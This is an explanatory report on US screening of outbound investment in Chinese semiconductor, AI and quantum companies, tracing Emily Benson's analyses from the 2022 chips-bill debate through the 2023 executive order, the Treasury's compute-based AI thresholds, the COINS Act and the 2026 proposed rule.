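# Emily Benson on US Screening of Outbound Investment in Chinese Chips and AI

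## What is outbound investment screening, and what has Emily Benson written about it?

Under outbound investment screening, a government bans certain investments that its citizens and firms make abroad, or requires the investors to report them. The United States has had such rules since 2 January 2025, when the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect. Before then, American governments had generally let people invest abroad freely. The rules cover American investment in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence. In December 2025 Congress wrote much of the programme into statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) describes.

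Emily Benson, a trade and technology analyst in Washington, was writing about outbound investment screening by 2022, when it was a contested provision in a bill about chip subsidies. She followed it through the executive order of August 2023 that led to the present programme. Her account is interesting partly because she and her co-authors wrote before there were any rules, and enough has happened since to check what they expected. She also covered the bargaining inside the administration, which is hard to reconstruct from the legal texts alone.

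### The two older tools

Benson explains outbound screening by starting with two powers the US government already had. One is the review of foreign investments in the United States by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS mostly reviews mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. If it finds a security risk, it can refer the deal to the president, who may block it, though this seldom happens. In her commentary *Trade and Investment Controls* (2022), Benson wrote that companies filed 187 notices in 2020, of which the committee investigated 88 and recommended rejecting one.

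Export controls apply to goods, software and technology rather than investments. A company needs a government licence, usually from the Commerce Department, to send listed items abroad. Congress first let the president restrict exports of war materials in 1940 and last overhauled the system in 2018. For most of that time, the aim was to keep advanced military technology from adversaries and to stop the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department went much further and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

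Neither power covered outbound investment. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described the gap in ChinaTalk's *Outbound Investment Controls* (2023), an interview he and Benson gave together. An American firm could not send China advanced chips, the software to design them or the machines to make them, but it could still invest in a Chinese company trying to make advanced chips or chipmaking software.

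### Benson and her writings

Benson joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, in 2021. In May 2023, CSIS named her director of its new Project on Trade and Technology (CSIS 2023). She had previously worked on sanctions and export controls at an international law firm for several years and managed transatlantic legislative relations for a European foundation. Both jobs have influenced her work, which nearly always compares American plans with European ones and tends to treat investment rules as related to export controls.

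She has since left the full-time post and is now Head of Strategy at Minerva Technology Futures, with a non-resident affiliation at CSIS, according to the Korea Economic Institute's biographical page, *Emily Benson*. The page also lists a period as senior adviser at the Commerce Department, in a unit concerned with risks to critical supply chains. Minerva advises on geopolitics and policy and specialises in AI, according to CEPA's *Kevin Allison*, a profile of the firm's founder.

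The 2022 commentary is the only one of her main texts on the subject that Benson wrote alone. Early in 2023 she wrote *Transatlantic Approaches to Outbound Investment Screening* with Francesca Ghiretti, then at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, and Daniel Elizalde. That spring she wrote *The United States Prepares to Screen Outbound Investment* with Margot Putnam. She covers the executive order most fully in *A New National Security Instrument*, which she wrote in August 2023 with Gregory C. Allen, the head of CSIS's AI centre. The ChinaTalk interview dates from the same week.

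She then turned to Europe. *The European Union's Economic Security Strategy Update*, which she wrote with Federico Steinberg and Pau Alvarez-Aragones in early 2024, has a short passage on outbound investment. *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*, written with Steinberg and published in December 2025, covers Europe's strategy, not the American statute of the same month. All of these are short commentaries for people who follow policy. They contain no original data and are valuable for their close observation and judgements.

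### From the 2018 law to the chips bill

Congress first seriously considered outbound screening in 2018, while it was rewriting both older tools. According to Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde, legislators worried that American venture capital was helping China advance in technologies with military uses. An early draft of that year's investment law would have set up a second committee, parallel to CFIUS, to review outbound investment. The proposal failed. The Congressional Research Service attributes this partly to business pressure and adds that Congress reformed export controls instead. Opponents could later cite that choice to argue that the government already had the tools it needed.

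Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, revived the idea in May 2021 with the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021*. Their bill would have created a committee of twelve agencies, chaired by the US Trade Representative, who leads trade negotiations. American businesses would have had to notify the committee before or after moving a "national critical capability" to a country of concern, or transferring one to an entity tied to such a country. These countries were the ones US law already classed as foreign adversaries, and the committee could add other non-market economies. The definition of critical capabilities began with medical supplies, medicines and protective equipment, followed by goods for critical infrastructure and for rebuilding after disasters, parts for weapons and intelligence systems, and the Defense Department's essential supply chains.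 The bill was a forerunner of a later rule about AI start-ups, but it named neither chips nor AI. It dates from the Covid pandemic, and its sponsors seem to have been at least as concerned about factories moving abroad as about capital doing so.

Industry and the Treasury objected to the bill, according to *Lawmakers Continue Push for Review of Outbound Investments*, a June 2022 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The sponsors failed to get the bill into the Senate's package on competition with China, but their allies put it into the House's rival package, which passed in February 2022, according to Hanke, Berkowitz and Ha's *As US-China Rivalry Intensifies, Congress Pushes to Further Decouple* (2022). While negotiators from the two chambers worked on a common text, the sponsors circulated a revision on 13 June.

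That revision, the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2022*, addressed several complaints. It left open who would chair the committee and named six countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Its list of capabilities now resembled a technology policy and included chip manufacturing, large batteries, critical minerals, pharmaceuticals, AI, biotechnology and quantum science. The bill would exempt small deals and "ordinary business transactions", such as selling a finished product to a customer. Parties to other covered deals would have to give 45 days' notice, and the president could suspend or prohibit deals the committee found too risky.

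The draft still covered a very wide range of activity. Its three main categories were investing in a critical capability or advising on its financing, building or operating such a capability in a listed country, and sharing know-how with an entity tied to a listed country. The test for such a tie was loose, since a company could qualify if an entity under a listed country's influence held five per cent of its voting shares. Hanke and colleagues thought that many American firms might be engaged in covered activities without knowing it. This helps explain why the concessions did not win businesses over.

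It is a little unclear who would have run the committee in the end. Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde name the Departments of Defense and Commerce as joint chairs, but neither the 2021 bill nor the June draft includes that arrangement, so they were presumably describing a later version.

### The arguments of 2022

Benson's 2022 commentary describes the dispute over the proposal at the time it failed. Supporters argued that American investment was strengthening critical industries in China, including advanced chipmaking, and so threatened national security. Critics answered that the Commerce Department could already stop sensitive technology from leaving the country, whether or not an investment was involved. The leading business groups attacked the bill in June and asked for a far narrower one. Benson wrote that the revisions did not satisfy them.

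In the Senate, Pat Toomey, a Republican, complained that there had been no public hearings and argued that existing export controls were sufficient. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, wanted Congress to address outbound investment in a different bill. The White House had long favoured screening but did not say so publicly until mid-July. By then a weaker version was also circulating, which would have asked for disclosure from firms that took money under the package and given the president no power to block anything. The proposal was still dropped on 19 July from the text that both chambers later passed. Benson reported these positions without taking a side.

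Congress did keep one restriction on investment in China. Manak explains in *Outbound Investment Screening Waits in the Wings* (2022) that a company that accepts manufacturing subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act may not materially expand its semiconductor capacity in China or certain other countries, with exceptions for older types of chip. Benson wrote that the restriction lasts ten years. It applies only to companies that take the subsidy, so it did not address the venture capital that had started the debate.

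The Treasury had meanwhile suggested a pilot programme to find out what risks outbound investment posed and what powers the government would need to address them. It would have covered far fewer transactions and blocked none. The idea drew little support in 2022, and Benson suspected that the Treasury was "likely happy" to see the whole issue go away for a while. A year later, data gathering became half of the design for outbound investment screening.

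In December 2022 Congress took up the matter again in its annual spending law, telling the Treasury and the Commerce Department to report within 60 days on how they might set up a programme and what it would cost. Benson wrote in her early 2023 piece that Congress had allocated no money for this, but she and Putnam later gave a figure of $20 million. The later figure is correct, since the law firm Wiley, in *Outbound Investment Initiative Appears in Omnibus Government Funding Package* (2022), lists $10 million for each department to consider such a programme. The two departments submitted nearly identical reports on 3 March 2023, according to *Biden Administration Plans for Outbound Investment Regulation Coming into Focus* by the law firm Akin Gump. The firm thought Congress had failed to legislate because its members could not agree on which risks to address, let alone how.

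### Why the order came late and narrow

By then the White House was drafting an executive order. Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde cited reports that officials might limit it to semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, leaving out biotechnology and batteries. A few months later Benson and Putnam wrote that the plan had narrowed during months of internal debate, with the Treasury trying to keep it "surgical". They noted that Taiwan and South Korea already had rules on outgoing investment, so the idea was less new than people in Washington thought. They also found scepticism in both parties. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, warned that America could not compete with China by becoming more like its Communist Party.

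Benson and Putnam overstated one difference between the congressional and White House plans. They wrote that Congress's proposal would only have required notifications, whereas the White House also wanted to ban some investments outright. That is true of the pared-down version of July 2022, but the June draft would also have let the president prohibit investments. The White House plan covered a narrower range of sectors and activities than the June draft, but it was not weaker in every respect.

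In the August 2023 ChinaTalk interview, Benson explained why the order came ten months after the October 2022 export controls. It had been "imminent" since those controls came out, she said, but their large effect across the foreign policy community had slowed it down. The delay gave other officials time to step in. She named Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen among those who wanted a tool that would protect national security without catching allies or too much else. Then, in July, the Senate voted for its own notification requirement, 91 to 6 by Benson and Allen's count, and the administration came under pressure to finish the order.

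Chorzempa's explanation in the same interview focused more on Congress. Some Republicans pushed for screening while others rejected it as an expansion of government, so legislators in effect told the administration to act by itself without agreeing on what the screening should cover. He was glad that officials had taken their time, since a careless rule could have hindered American investment in allied countries whose firms had subsidiaries in China. The two accounts are largely compatible, because a White House without clear instructions from Congress had good reason to listen to its most cautious department.

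Benson's account of the narrowing is well supported, because her two earlier pieces from 2023 describe it as it happened. She is the only source for the claim that the October controls caused the delay. She said the talks had been "very much under wraps", and she did not explain how the controls caused it. The allies' reaction is one plausible explanation. Washington had issued the controls without their agreement, and Benson and Allen wrote that allies and companies had felt poorly briefed on the reasons. After that, officials would probably have wanted the next measure to be smaller and easier to defend.

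President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023.

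## What would screening add to export controls?

In their August 2023 CSIS commentary on the order, Benson and Allen argued for screening on the grounds that neither export controls nor CFIUS covered outgoing capital, by which they meant "both funding and know-how".

Chorzempa said in the ChinaTalk interview that export controls give Chinese companies a reason to make the products the controls deny them. American money could help them do so, until China no longer needed the American products and the controls lost their force. Benson and Allen similarly thought the Treasury's plans for chips were meant to keep Americans from helping China get round the controls. The proposed bans on investing in chip design software, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips closely followed those controls.

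Suppose a company in Shanghai designs AI chips. An American software firm needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell it tools for designing the most advanced chips. Before 2025, an American venture fund could buy a tenth of the same company and put a partner on its board without telling the US government. Even a partner who brought no software, drawings or technical data could help the company hire engineers, find customers and persuade other investors to join the next funding round. The 2023 Treasury notice called such help "intangible benefits" and also listed the standing that a company gains from a well-known backer. Export controls do not cover these benefits, which might help the company produce a working chip sooner. The Treasury programme now bans such an investment if the chips are advanced enough.

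Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security gave the real example of Huawei, the telecoms company, in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022). The Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars most American technology from reaching listed companies. The list does not apply to capital, and they wrote that no law prohibited investment in Huawei.

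The United States already had some controls on outgoing money, however. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease noted that the Treasury could stop Americans from trading the public securities of listed Chinese defence and surveillance companies, and that the export rules barred Americans from financing foreign military intelligence services. Most private stakes in start-ups fell outside both. The president also had the legal power to act. The 2023 order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Kilcrease (2024), in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, considered sufficient, although she thought a new statute would last longer. Benson and Allen were right that the United States lacked a programme, but overstated the case a little in writing that it lacked the authority.

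### The redundancy objection

A few months earlier, in a CSIS commentary, Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde had described redundancy as "perhaps the most foundational concern" about screening. An investment doesn't in itself transfer technology, and if a deal requires the investor to hand over technology, that transfer already needs a licence. If the board member in Shanghai passes on an American company's chip designs, the Commerce Department can treat this as an unlicensed export. On this view, screening adds control only over money and general business advice, which the Chinese company may be able to get elsewhere.

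The objection fitted the debate of 2018, which, as Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease explain, centred on joint ventures that might pass American technology to Chinese partners. In December 2024, after the order had been issued and weeks before the Treasury programme took effect, the Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that opponents still thought sanctions and export controls could deal with the risks.

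Benson's views in the two commentaries are closer than they seem. Straight after setting out the objection, Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde make the gap argument too, adding that investment in start-ups could help Chinese companies develop new technologies even without any technical transfer. The point is oddly placed, because the next sentence begins "This redundancy", as though the point supported the objection. Later they describe the same gap in European rules, which did not cover a European company's investment in a Chinese maker of militarily useful technology if no goods or services went with it.

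The proposal changed during 2023. Early in the year, the main text under discussion was still the failed congressional bill, whose June 2022 draft covered the sharing of know-how as well as investment and so overlapped more with export controls. Ghiretti, Benson and Elizalde wrote only that "elements of the proposal" were redundant. By August there was a narrower plan for three sectors. Benson and Allen presented its closeness to export controls as an advantage that made the whole system more airtight, and did not mention the redundancy objection.

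Benson was more cautious when she spoke for herself that week. In the ChinaTalk interview, she called it a "perceived gap" in trade and investment authority. She said "I think there probably is" when discussing whether the law had a gap, and she wanted the Treasury to collect more information first. The emphasis changed considerably between the two commentaries, but her view seems to have changed very little. She accepted throughout that investment could help Chinese companies without any transfer of technology, but did not claim to know how much.

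Others have made the argument more forcefully. The economist Derek Scissors told a congressional commission that the treatment of outbound investment was "nonsensical in combination with other policies", pointing to the existing limits on Chinese purchases of American technology (Scissors, 2024). *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who said that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Singleton's claim is about the size of the effect, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the legal gap existed.

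### How much American money was there?

Benson and Allen expected few deals to fall under the rules and described the American effect on Chinese AI development as minimal. They mentioned an estimate, from a letter by the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher, that Chinese companies with military ties held over $200 billion of American capital, but said the lack of data made this nearly impossible to confirm. These concessions fit awkwardly with their remark about "mounting evidence" that American capital was helping China's military. Both could be true if a handful of deals did most of the harm, but Benson and Allen offered little evidence of such deals.

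Their main source was a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its researchers used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, to look for American investors in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. They found 167, who took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17 per cent. Those deals brought 251 companies $40.2 billion, 37 per cent of all the money that Chinese AI companies raised in the period. About nine in ten of the deals with American investors were at venture capital stages.

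The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal with at least one American participant, so if an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. The researchers could not tell how much of that money came from American investors. Based on the figures, deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million, against $37 million for the rest. American backing may have attracted other investors, or American funds may have preferred companies that were already doing well.

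Benson and Allen took two examples from the study. In one, an American company invested alongside a Chinese company on the Entity List, and in the other, American investors "transacted with" SenseTime, a facial recognition company that was later added to the list. According to the South China Morning Post, GSR Ventures had invested in a Chinese AI company together with the blacklisted speech recognition firm iFlyTek, and two other American investors had backed Chinese AI companies alongside SenseTime before it was blacklisted. These were shared investments in third companies, so they are weaker evidence than direct American investment in a blacklisted firm would be.

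A later investigation by the House Select Committee on China found more direct links. According to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*, five American venture firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that worked on AI and other critical technologies or had ties to the military or state surveillance, and had also provided expertise or other benefits. Ji, in *China tech*, reports that over $1 billion went to more than 150 chip companies, including over $50 million to SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker. The committee chose these firms as case studies, so its total is weak evidence about American investors in general. But it did find that some American money reached companies that export controls were meant to hold back.

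American investment in China had already shrunk by the time of the order. Bauerle Danzman's *Statement for the Record* (2024) uses figures from PitchBook, another commercial database, which cover acquisitions, private equity and venture capital but miss deals that nobody has reported publicly. In these figures, investment peaked in 2018, and in 2023 it was 30 per cent of its 2021 level. Bauerle Danzman thought American policy and Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies were both likely causes. In the sectors the order named, the sums were small and nearly all venture capital, mostly for chips. The other named sectors together received only about $700 million in 2020. Americans were still the largest foreign investors in these technologies, and she warned that even small deals could matter if they brought money and expertise to a few key companies.

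More recent figures suggest that foreign investors now have a small role, though it has not shrunk steadily. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, count Chinese AI venture deals with any foreign participant. These deals made up 9 to 10 per cent of total deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, 3.7 per cent in 2023 and 7.1 per cent in 2025. The share jumped to 21.6 per cent in the first months of 2026, but foreigners took part in only 2.9 per cent of deals, or about eight, so a few large rounds explain the jump. China Innovation Watch, using data from the research firm Dealroom on start-ups of all kinds, reports that the American share of funding fell from over 20 per cent in 2017 and 2018 to under 2 per cent in early 2025.

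The databases give very different figures for the earlier period. CSET's 37 per cent covers only deals with American investors, yet it is about four times PitchBook's peak figure for all foreign investors. The two may define AI companies differently, or classify the Chinese branches of American funds differently. It seems safe to conclude that American participation fell a long way, but not to give a precise starting level.

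### Can China replace American investors?

In the ChinaTalk interview, Chorzempa said the key question was how much Chinese firms in sensitive sectors need American venture capital. He regarded the money as largely interchangeable. He was also unsure that American investors offered much else that a Chinese investor with years at an American venture firm could not, and he had seen no rigorous argument that their know-how and networks helped Chinese companies greatly. Jordan Schneider, the host, replied that the most promising Chinese companies kept accepting American investors, so presumably they valued them. This is some evidence that American investors offer more than money, but a company may also accept them because the price is good.

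Recent figures support Chorzempa's argument about money. By Tng and George's figures, deals without any foreign investor made up about 93 per cent of the value of Chinese AI venture investment in 2025. Investors linked to the Chinese government took part in more than 140 deals that year, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. Total investment was less than half its 2021 peak, so domestic investors did not make up for the whole decline, but Chinese AI companies could still raise rounds of $500 million or more.

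Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease largely agree with him about money. Kilcrease told the same commission as Scissors that China has ample capital and that other sources can easily replace passive American investment. She wanted the rules to concentrate on "smart money", meaning investment that brings management expertise or other non-technical know-how. Her main example is a chip factory. Export controls can cover the essential technical knowledge, but the operators also have to manage complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and find a workable commercial strategy. She argued that export controls could never suitably cover these skills. Start-ups often fail, and she thought that coaching, contacts and a famous investor's name could decide whether one survives.

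Bauerle Danzman added that export controls work poorly for emerging technologies, and that early investors may be helping a company long before it has a product to sell. In the Shanghai example, control lists might include nothing that resembles what the company is working on.

This is a good answer to the claim that screening is redundant, because it identifies help that export licensing misses, but it does not really answer Chorzempa's doubt about how much that help is worth. Kilcrease supports the point about start-ups with a passage from the CSET study, whose data cover deals, not the effects of investors' advice. A better test would compare similar Chinese start-ups with and without American backers, but none of these authors attempts that comparison. The recent fall in American investment does not settle the question either, since companies that had American help in 2018 can keep using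 what they learned.

If know-how is the real concern, a rule about investment is also an imperfect way to control it. Bauerle Danzman warned that investors could pass on the same expertise without buying a stake, by moving into consulting, lending to start-ups or university research partnerships. She also thought the 2023 Treasury notice relied too heavily on formal shareholder rights, because influence in China is often informal. She proposed an "intangible benefits test", which would cover a deal if the investor gained control or certain governance rights, took part in important decisions, or provided services such as management expertise. This test would fit the concern about know-how more closely, but it would still apply only where there was an investment.

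### What American investors learn

Benson raised a drawback of screening that gets less attention in the joint commentaries. She said in the ChinaTalk interview that as the United States cuts its ties to Chinese technology sectors, it knows less and less about what is happening in them. That makes it harder for officials to judge where America still leads and where China may be pulling ahead, which they need to know to design good policies.

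Chorzempa illustrated the point with an argument from McHenry, the House committee chair who opposed screening. CFIUS keeps Chinese investors off the boards of sensitive American companies because they might learn secrets. By the same reasoning, an American on the board of a Chinese AI company could learn things useful to the United States. Chorzempa also recalled that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, once opposed selling China digital telecoms equipment because analogue networks were easier to spy on. The agency changed its mind when it realised that China would otherwise buy digital equipment from someone else, and that it would at least be familiar with American equipment.

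The loss is hard to measure, since a venture investor has no general duty to tell the government what it learns. But if a board member can teach a Chinese company a great deal, the board member can probably learn a great deal there too. Which side gains more probably depends on who is ahead in the technology, and Chorzempa objected to the assumption that the United States is always ahead.

Mandatory reporting can replace some of the lost knowledge. Kilcrease wanted it to cover even passive investments at first, because there is little existing data on the technology of the companies that receive the money. But investors report only the deals that the rules still allow. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposed rule of October, mentions about 100 notifications so far, all from the chip and AI industries. According to the Rhodium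 Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, the same proposal would ban investment in any AI system, whereas the current rules depend on the system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. If the Treasury adopts that ban, it will lose most of the notifications it now receives about Chinese AI companies, and Benson's warning will apply more strongly than it did to the plan she was discussing.

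## How did Benson judge the 2023 order, and how have her forecasts fared?

In their CSIS commentary, Benson and Allen conditionally supported the 2023 order, calling it a step towards stopping American capital from advancing foreign military capabilities. They said allies and American companies should see its value if the administration kept the new tool "lean" and could show that it helped national security.

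The order required the Treasury to write the rules. President Biden issued it under emergency powers, so he did not need a vote in Congress. But a president has to renew the declaration of emergency every year, as Biden did in August 2024, and a successor can let it lapse.

Benson and Allen described a two-tier system. The Treasury would ban deals that posed an immediate threat and require reports on a wider group, mainly to learn how much Americans were investing and in what. Unlike CFIUS, it did not plan to review deals one by one, so investors would have to work out for themselves which rules applied. They would have 30 days after closing a deal to report it, by which time the money would have moved. In the ChinaTalk interview, Benson called this timing "a very concrete signal that this is to collect more information".

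The tiers worked differently for each technology. For chips, the Treasury planned to ban investment in the most advanced work and require reports on the rest. For quantum technology, it planned only bans, which would cover quantum computers and their components as well as certain sensors and networks. Barath Harithas, of the Project on Trade and Technology, suggested in CSIS's *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade* (2024) that this was because quantum computing was young enough for the United States to act first, whereas the chip controls had come after China built up its own industry. The plans for AI were the least settled and have changed the most since.

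### The case for a lean rule

Benson and Allen expected the order to cover few deals and thought the existing data were poor, so they had reason to favour a small programme that gathered information. In the interview, Benson asked whether the data would justify setting up the programme at all, and answered "I'm not sure."

Two weeks before the order, the Senate had voted for a different approach. Its amendment to the annual defence bill, which passed by 91 to 6, would have made investors report deals 14 days before completing them. It covered more technologies than the order, including hypersonic systems and satellite communications. Officials would have had time to object to a deal, but the amendment banned nothing and gave them no new power to stop it.

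Representative Gallagher, who chaired the House's China committee, asked the White House for a broader tool in the letter that Benson and Allen cited. He complained that America had given the Chinese Communist Party "unconstrained access to our capital markets". The order did little to change that, since the rules that followed exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares.

In the interview, Schneider asked why the Treasury would cover only three technologies if it mainly wanted data, when a White House list of critical technologies had fifteen. The objection is fair, because reporting would add little to a fund's costs. The Treasury later assumed that a report would take about 50 hours to prepare, or $11,000 to $14,500 at its estimated labour costs, which is a small sum for a fund investing millions. Requiring reports on more technologies would have given the government more data without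 banning anything else. But investors in many more industries would have had to check their Chinese deals against the rules, and business groups had fought such broad coverage in 2022.

### One deal under three sets of rules

Suppose an American venture fund pays $5 million for a stake in a Chinese company whose general-purpose language model took 10^24 computing operations to train. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was on that scale, according to Harithas's rough guide. The company sells its model to ordinary businesses and is not on any American blacklist.

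Under the 2023 Treasury notice, the fund would probably have had nothing to report. The Treasury sorted AI systems by purpose and was considering a ban on investment in those designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. It would have required reports on investment in systems for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity, digital forensics, covert listening and tracking people's location without their cooperation. A general chatbot, however capable, fits none of these descriptions.

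Within days, Schneider said that AI researchers still disagreed about whether specialised or general models would prevail, yet the Treasury had framed the risk in terms of specialised ones. If general models prevailed, he said, a country would need only the biggest one, which it could apply to "any nefarious thing". Benson and Allen listed the same end uses in their commentary but did not raise this problem.

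The Treasury addressed this in its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), by adding tests based on computing power. Since 2 January 2025, investors have had to report a stake in a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10^23 operations to train, whatever the model's purpose. They may not invest if training took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

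The model in the example falls between the two general limits, so the fund may buy its stake but has to tell the Treasury within 30 days of closing. Its report must include the price, the commercial reasons for the deal, the fund's shareholding and board seats, and the known uses of the company's products. The deal would be illegal if the company intended the model for military use, or if the Commerce Department had put the company on its Entity List.

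The limit for the ban was fairly generous. In a June 2024 draft, the Treasury had asked for views on setting it at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Harithas cited figures from the research group Epoch AI, which knew of five Chinese models above 10^24 in April 2024 and none above 10^25. On those figures, the Treasury's chosen limit would not have covered any existing Chinese model by size alone.

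Harithas thought the Treasury had probably included general models because people can adapt them cheaply for harmful purposes. But he found any limit on computing power somewhat arbitrary. A small model trained on good data can outperform a large one at a particular task, and developers can avoid a limit by combining several smaller models. The limits also become outdated quickly. Only 11 models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2020, compared with 81 in 2024.

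The 2026 proposed rule would bar the fund from investing. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the Treasury would ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, so reporting the deal would no longer be enough. The draft uses the term "super intelligence systems" instead of "AI" because President Trump renamed the technology by executive order in September, according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026).

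Analysts at Rhodium Group write that the Treasury dropped the computing limits because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. That is a good reason to give up a fixed number, but it only weakly supports banning everything below it. The Treasury could have raised the limits regularly, or kept the reporting tier for smaller models. In 2024 it considered covering the whole AI sector but rejected the idea, partly because the economic cost would have been "significantly greater" and partly to avoid including purely commercial systems.

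The change is odd from the fund's point of view. In early 2024, the Chinese company it invested in had one of China's larger known models, and the fund did not yet have to report the deal. By late 2026, a model of that size was far behind the frontier, yet the Treasury was proposing to ban the investment.

### Timing and the number of deals

Benson and Allen expected the rules to take effect "sometime in 2024", but the rules took effect on 2 January 2025, two days after the year ended. The Treasury received 60 comment letters on its notice, published the full draft in June 2024 and issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, the same date as the White House's *Addressing U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024).

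They also expected the number of covered deals to stay low, and so far it seems to have. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reported about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors. When it wrote the rules, the Treasury estimated that there would be 318 potentially covered deals a year and, to get an upper limit on costs, assumed that investors would have to report all of them. At that rate, it would have received over 550 notifications by October 2026.

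The count is still a poor guide to how much investment the rules affect. It leaves out deals that investors abandoned because of the rules or never considered, as well as exempt deals, such as stakes of up to $2 million in a foreign investment fund. The Treasury did not give the total value of the notified investments. Since each American investor in a funding round may have to report separately, 100 notifications could represent fewer than 100 rounds.

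In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 for not reporting that a subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to Wiseman and Tang. The Treasury has also been watching for other deals that investors did not report or should not have made.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether the rules apply. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its legal base to Singapore. The 2026 proposed rule would make such a move less useful, because the Treasury would also look at where a company does most of its business.

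Benson and Allen were therefore probably right about the number of deals, but the figure does not show whether the programme works. American investment in Chinese technology had fallen a long way before the order, so the count might have been low under almost any rules.

### The COINS Act and the 2026 proposed rule

Benson and Allen wrote that the House and Senate would have to resolve the differences between the amendment and the order, and that the vote signalled "a resounding bipartisan consensus" to act, but they did not forecast whether or when Congress would pass a law. Members still disagreed about what to do, and the amendment never became law. The Congressional Research Service lists rival bills that would have required reports or case-by-case reviews of deals, banned investment in key sectors, or imposed sanctions on particular companies.

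President Trump signed the COINS Act on 18 December 2025, more than two years after the Senate vote. Congress kept the two tiers of the 2023 order and put the programme into the Defense Production Act. The programme therefore no longer depends on a yearly emergency declaration, but the new provisions expire after seven years. The act extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and beyond the original technologies to supercomputing and hypersonic systems. It also authorises sanctions on certain companies with Chinese ties. From June 2027 the administration must report to Congress every year on enforcement, and these reports should be more informative than the number of notifications.

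The act gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. The Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December and a final rule due by 13 March 2027. The current rules stay in force until then, and the new ones would not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

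Congress had not named biotechnology, but it allowed the Treasury to add technologies, and the Treasury chose to add this one. The Treasury would go straight to banning investment in Chinese companies that use biological systems to make drugs, vaccines or biofuels, and in makers of brain-computer interfaces, among others. Analysts at Rhodium Group had expected it to begin by requiring reports, to learn where the risks were, and to ban investment in at most a few niches with clear military uses.

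The Treasury's reasons for the biotechnology plan include the spread of biological weapons, which resembles the military concern behind the 2023 order. They also include harm to American supply chains, which is closer to the worries about medical supplies that led to the Casey-Cornyn bill of 2021. The plan is a large departure from the lean tool that Benson and Allen favoured, because the Treasury would ban a wide range of investments without first collecting any reports on them.

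### Ordinary business

Benson and Allen warned that the order could chill normal business investment in China and, over the long run, make foreigners less willing to invest in the United States. They described this as a risk, which is harder to check than a predicted date. The U.S. Treasury expected little effect. In the final rule, it estimated the direct cost to investors at between $4.2 million and $9.2 million a year and thought companies would give up permitted deals in only "a very small number of cases". It admitted that such effects were very hard to measure.

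The 2026 proposed rule makes the warning more relevant. According to Rhodium Group, the rule's definition of an AI system includes anything that runs on a model, such as industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars. An American carmaker that wanted a joint venture with a Chinese self-driving company could be in the same position as the venture fund. The draft would also make American executives at foreign companies report certain deals they direct, which might make those companies more cautious about giving Americans such jobs.

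Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told Wiseman and Tang that the draft "will require more substantial compliance programs". Law firms sell compliance advice, but his prediction is plausible because many more companies would have to check whether a Chinese partner develops AI. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the effect on foreign investment in the United States as an open question.

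### China's response

When Benson and Allen wrote, Beijing had recently banned chips made by the American company Micron from critical infrastructure and announced licensing rules for exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips. Benson and Allen expected some response to the order but thought Beijing was unlikely to reply in kind. Foreign investment in China was falling steeply and the economy was weak, so they judged that China could not "currently afford" a major retaliation. They thought any response would probably be asymmetrical, to avoid scaring off investors from other countries.

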